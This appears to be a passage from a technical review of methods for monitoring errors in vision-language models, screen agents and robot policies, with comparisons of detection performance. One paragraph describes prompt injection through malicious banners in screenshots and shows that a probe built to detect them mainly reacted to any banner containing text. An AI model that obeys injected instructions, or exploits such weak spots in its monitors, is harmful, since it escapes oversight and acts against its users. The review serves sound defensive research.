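Other detectors have at least been tested on unfamiliar data. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) trained an attention-based detector on POPE and tested it on questions from Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. It scored 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training on VOC and testing on POPE gave only 0.75, so a detector that transfers well in one direction may transfer less well in the other. *VIB-Probe* (2026) went further by training on a single POPE subset and testing on both open-ended descriptions and other yes/no benchmarks.

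### What an alarm is worth

Even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because the share of correct alarms also depends on how often the model errs. If a model gets 10% of 10,000 questions wrong, a monitor that catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct answers will raise 800 correct alarms and 900 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
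|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,700 alarms, 800 (47%) are correct. If the model got just 2% of the questions wrong, the same monitor would catch 160 errors and raise 980 false alarms, so 14% of its alarms would be correct.

The rates in this example are realistic. The *HALP* probe for Molmo-7B caught 80% of errors, and its reported precision implies false alarms on about 10% of correct answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe caught 57% of errors, and 49% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Kogilathota and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test questions, so the probes would probably do slightly worse on new questions.

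The monitor is still useful, because withholding every flagged answer lowers the error rate among the rest from 10% to 2.4% (200 of 8,300). The error rate among the answers given is the selective risk, and the share of questions answered, here 83%, is the coverage. Any monitor can reduce its selective risk by withholding more answers, so monitors should be compared at the same coverage. Selective risk at 90% coverage is the error rate among the 90% of answers with the lowest risk scores. If the 1,000 riskiest of the 10,000 answers include 600 errors, the other 9,000 contain 400, and the selective risk is 4.4%.

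A person who reviews a flagged answer may still miss the error. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 40 volunteers short descriptions of images and 15 seconds to find any wrong word. Everyone rejected a false claim that a sky was cloudless, but only one in five noticed that a boat was wrongly described as wooden. The final dataset had 351 errors that people found easily and 219 that they mostly missed or took a long time to find. A reviewer with more time, or with the doubtful words marked, would presumably do better.

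Obvious and elusive errors also correspond to different directions in the models' internal vectors. These directions overlap, since removing the one for obvious errors from Qwen2.5-VL-3B reduced obvious errors by 32% and elusive ones by 25%. Even so, a monitor tuned on obvious errors may be weaker on elusive ones, which people most need help with.

### Attention during a long answer

Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, so a reading taken at the start may be out of date by the end. Raghu and Pandev tracked attention through the answers of three such models. They used 300 questions each from MathVista, HallusionBench (which includes images altered to mislead) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level science). Annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image needed for the answer.

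They measured attention at seven points, from the first word of the reasoning to the last word of the answer. At each point, they added up the attention to the boxed patches in six layers they had chosen for each model. These layers were early in Qwen3-VL and near the middle in GLM. The table shows how much attention fell between the first and last points. In each cell, the first figure is for the whole image and the second is for the boxed evidence.

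| Model | MathVista | HallusionBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83% / 82% | 65% / 57% | 85% / 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87% / 86% | 78% / 78% | 91% / 90% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 68% / 69% | 88% / 91% | 82% / 79% |

Attention to the evidence fell by more than half in every case, and attention to the image as a whole fell by about the same proportion. The growing length of the text could cause both declines by itself, although Raghu and Pandev call the decay "evidence-specific". In Qwen3-VL-8B, the measured layers also come well before those that contain its visual retrieval heads, so the model could still be finding the right region in those later layers.

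Low attention to the image has some connection with errors. At the last word of the answer, attention to the image was lower for wrong answers in all nine combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in five. On MathVista, however, wrong answers began with more attention to the image than right ones.

A simpler signal generally worked better. Raghu and Pandev computed the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities and averaged it over the whole response. Wrong answers had higher average entropy in all nine combinations. Entropy over the final answer alone was unreliable. For example, GLM's wrong answers on HallusionBench had lower entropy (0.055) than its right ones (0.096).

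They then trained simple classifiers on one benchmark and tested them on another, for a total of 18 transfers across the three models. Whole-response entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.85. Adding measures of attention to the image raised the AUROC in 4 transfers and lowered it in the other 14.

Entropy had an advantage in this comparison, though, because its classifier had only one input. Such a classifier ranks answers by that input whatever the training data, unless training reverses the order. The entropy classifier's AUROC on a given benchmark was therefore the same whichever of the other two it was trained on. A classifier with several inputs has to learn how to weight them, and the weights it learns on one benchmark may not suit another.

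### A veto for answers that ignore the image

Raghu and Pandev also tried using attention as a veto. They first withheld the answers with the highest entropy, then withheld the 5% of the remaining answers with the least attention to the image during the reasoning. Finally, they relaxed the entropy threshold until the system again answered 90% of the questions.

The veto lowered selective risk in 6 of the 18 transfers and raised it in 12. The table gives the reported changes in percentage points, where a negative number means a lower error rate among the answers given.

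| Benchmark | Model | Change in selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −1.94 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.66 |
| HallusionBench | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −1.11 |
| MathVista | GLM-4.6V-Flash | +1.87 |
| MathVista | Qwen3-VL-2B | +1.86 |
| MathVista | Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.20 |

On MMMU-Pro, confident answers with little attention to the image were wrong 20–40% of the time, compared with 0–6% for confident answers with more attention. On MathVista, none of the confident answers with little attention were wrong. These groups contained only two to eight answers each, so the contrast is suggestive at best. One proposed explanation is that a model solving a mathematics problem can read the numbers off a figure once and then work with symbols, so low attention to the image later is harmless. A science question about a diagram may require the model to keep looking at it.

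Raghu and Pandev fitted a statistical model to estimate where confidence combined with low attention is dangerous. They say it perfectly predicts where the veto helps, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The statistical model's strongest warning was for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro, but the six successes seem to be the first three rows of the table, each counted once for each of two training sets, which would put Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro among the failures.

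To use the veto, a system must first determine whether a question requires continued attention to the image. Raghu and Pandev assume the task type is known and leave automatic classification to future work. Until such a classifier exists, whole-response entropy is the safer default, although it can't detect a fluent, confident answer that isn't based on the image.

### Agents that use a screen

A screen-using agent receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the export menu", and outputs the coordinates of a click. A wrong click can send a payment or delete a file, but *SafeGround* (2026) points out that current models give no confidence estimate with the coordinates.

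Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, derive an estimate from the coordinate digits. An error in the hundreds digit moves the click by at least 100 units and usually off the target, while an error in the units digit often makes no difference. They therefore weight the entropy H of each digit by its place value:

uncertainty = (100 · H(hundreds) + 10 · H(tens) + H(units)) / 111

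In one example, a correct click had an entropy of 0.19 for the hundreds digit and 2.29 for the units digit, while a wrong click had 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average makes the correct click look more uncertain (1.41 against 0.92), and the weighted average reverses the order (0.35 against 1.90). The table gives AUROC for three agents on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional desktop software.

| Method | Cost | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
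|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the click is right | 2× | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Compare ten sampled clicks | 10× | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Plain average of digit entropy | 1× | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Weighted average of digit entropy | 1× | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the digits' entropy at all, and the weighting adds about 0.02. The method is less reliable on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier benchmark, where it scored 0.60 for MAI-UI-8B. The method uses the model's output probabilities, not its layers. The study didn't compare it with a probe on hidden vectors, so it is unclear whether layer evidence would add anything.

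A monitor that reads attention has to read it at the right token. *Decoupling What from Where* (2026) measured how much of a click model's image attention fell near the target. At the last token of the prompt, the share was about 4%, not far above the 2.6% expected by chance. At the token that predicts the vertical coordinate, it was 10–11% in two versions of the model. The researchers had already supplied the correct horizontal coordinate, which may have helped the model find the target. In ordinary use, a wrong horizontal coordinate could draw attention to the wrong place, which would also be useful for a monitor to detect.

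Agents also face prompt injection, in which a web page or another source contains instructions meant to hijack them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors to detect malicious banners in screenshots. It separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, on test data from 20 browsing sessions. They then put other banners in the same places:

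| Banner | Compared with clean screenshots | Malicious banner compared with this one |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe's confidence was as high for gibberish as for an attack, so it had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it. The 0.718 result is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it comes from only five harmless instructions. Testing only on clean screenshots would not have revealed this problem.

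Even a perfect grounding monitor would not catch errors in the software around the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) surveys failures in screen-agent software and attributes 26.3% of them to tools that gave the agent missing, outdated or mismatched information about the screen. One tool always reported a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. With such a tool, the model could attend to the right button and still click in the wrong place.

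An external monitor can check the agent's proposed action instead of its layers. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a method that marks the proposed click with a red cross on the screenshot, then has another model predict what the click would do. This needs no access to the agent's layers, but it requires running a second model, which can make its own grounding errors.

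### Robots

Robot-control models built on VLMs produce movements instead of text, and monitors can read their vectors at every step. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5, an open robot model, to estimate how much of a task remains. The training data consisted only of successful runs, with a label that falls steadily from 1 to 0. The monitor compares the probe's estimate with a schedule based on the average length μ of a successful run:

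score at time t = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / μ)

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. An estimate that 0.60 of the task remains gives a score of 0.35, which means the robot is behind schedule.

In 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the monitor separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.91. SAFE, a detector that also learns from failures, reached 0.93. The progress probe generalised well to tasks absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.90. But with false alarms on 5% of successful runs, it caught no failures in the first quarter of the available time and 64% by the end.

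Part of the result may come from elapsed time alone, since a failed run can continue long after a successful one would have ended. At step 300, the schedule in the example above is −0.5, so even an estimate that the task is finished gives a score of 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the probe with a simple timer. That comparison would show how much the internal vectors contribute.

The results on a real robot arm are less stable. When judging individual moments, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The reported average is 0.78, although the six task scores average 0.72. The probe scored much higher on the coffee task, 0.84, when it had not been trained on that task. Such swings are not surprising with only 20 runs per task.

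*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm when the last layer's vectors are unusual compared with the training data, or when successive plans for the same movement are inconsistent. Both this alarm and the progress probe show only that something about the run is abnormal, not whether the robot has found the right object.

Attention can be a misleading signal for monitoring. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers moved the target object while keeping the instruction the same. In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new place, but the arm still mostly made the movement it had learned for that instruction in training. A monitor based on that attention would have missed the failure. After an adjustment to the model, the arm reached the target in 53% of runs, up from 22%.

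Masking objects gives more direct evidence of what a robot depends on, which differs between models. *VLA-Trace* (2026) replaced the target with background, and success fell by 76 points for π0.5 and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT. The original OpenVLA lost 48 points when the target was masked and 69 when the robot itself was masked. A monitor that tracks only the target would therefore miss much of what OpenVLA relies on.

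### Calibrating a monitor for a particular model

A layer number from one model cannot be copied to another. The evidence suggests a procedure for finding where to read in each model, though no study has tested all of its steps together.

1. Collect questions from the intended task, with boxes around the evidence, and find the heads or layers that attend to those boxes. Raghu and Pandev used 100 examples to choose layers, and as few as five to ten may be enough for retrieval heads. Read at the tokens where the model writes its answer as well as at the end of the prompt.

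2. Mask the chosen heads and the boxed region, and check that accuracy falls. Compare the heads with others from the same layers. In a click model, *GUI-AIMA* (2025) kept only the 30% of heads with the highest grounding weights, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro stayed at about 53.5%. With only the lowest 30% it fell to 38.1%.

3. Replace the image with a grey one and with a photograph from another question. If the risk scores hardly change, the monitor is reading the wording. A classifier that receives only the question gives a second check, and inputs that match the dangerous cases in appearance, like the scrambled banners, give a third.

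4. Set the threshold on one group of tasks and measure performance on others. Report the share of correct alarms at the error rate expected in use, and selective risk at a fixed coverage. Include whole-response entropy as a baseline.

5. Repeat all of this after any fine-tuning, since training a model to produce robot actions changed which layers were best for reading depth. A new image resolution or prompt format could also move the readings.

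The fourth step needs the most data. A tester needs roughly 250 errors to measure a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. A model that is wrong 10% of the time must answer about 2,500 questions to produce that many errors, and one that is wrong 2% of the time must answer about 12,500.

### Cost, access and deployed models

Reading a hidden vector adds little computation because the model computes it anyway. Kogilathota and colleagues' probes took 10–15 milliseconds per question, less than 1% of the time needed to write a typical answer. Processing all 10,000 questions with eight models and training the probes took about 10 hours on one consumer graphics card. The linear robot probe took 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for an external model that judges progress from video.

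Attention weights take more compute to collect because the fast attention software that most systems use doesn't store them. Raghu and Pandev had to reload each model in a slower mode and run it seven more times per answer. That is practical for an audit but takes a lot of compute for live monitoring. People also have to draw boxes, but only during calibration.

Both kinds of reading require access to the model's internals. Anyone can get this for an open-weight model, but usually only the provider can for a closed commercial model. Outside users may get word probabilities, which are enough for an entropy monitor. Otherwise, they have to check the output.

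No public laboratory document appears to describe a deployed model that uses layer readings to check whether its answers are grounded in an image, though providers may use internal monitors they haven't disclosed. In the nearest example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a separate safety reasoning model that checks both user-supplied and generated images for policy violations. It probably would not detect that a model had misread a traffic light.
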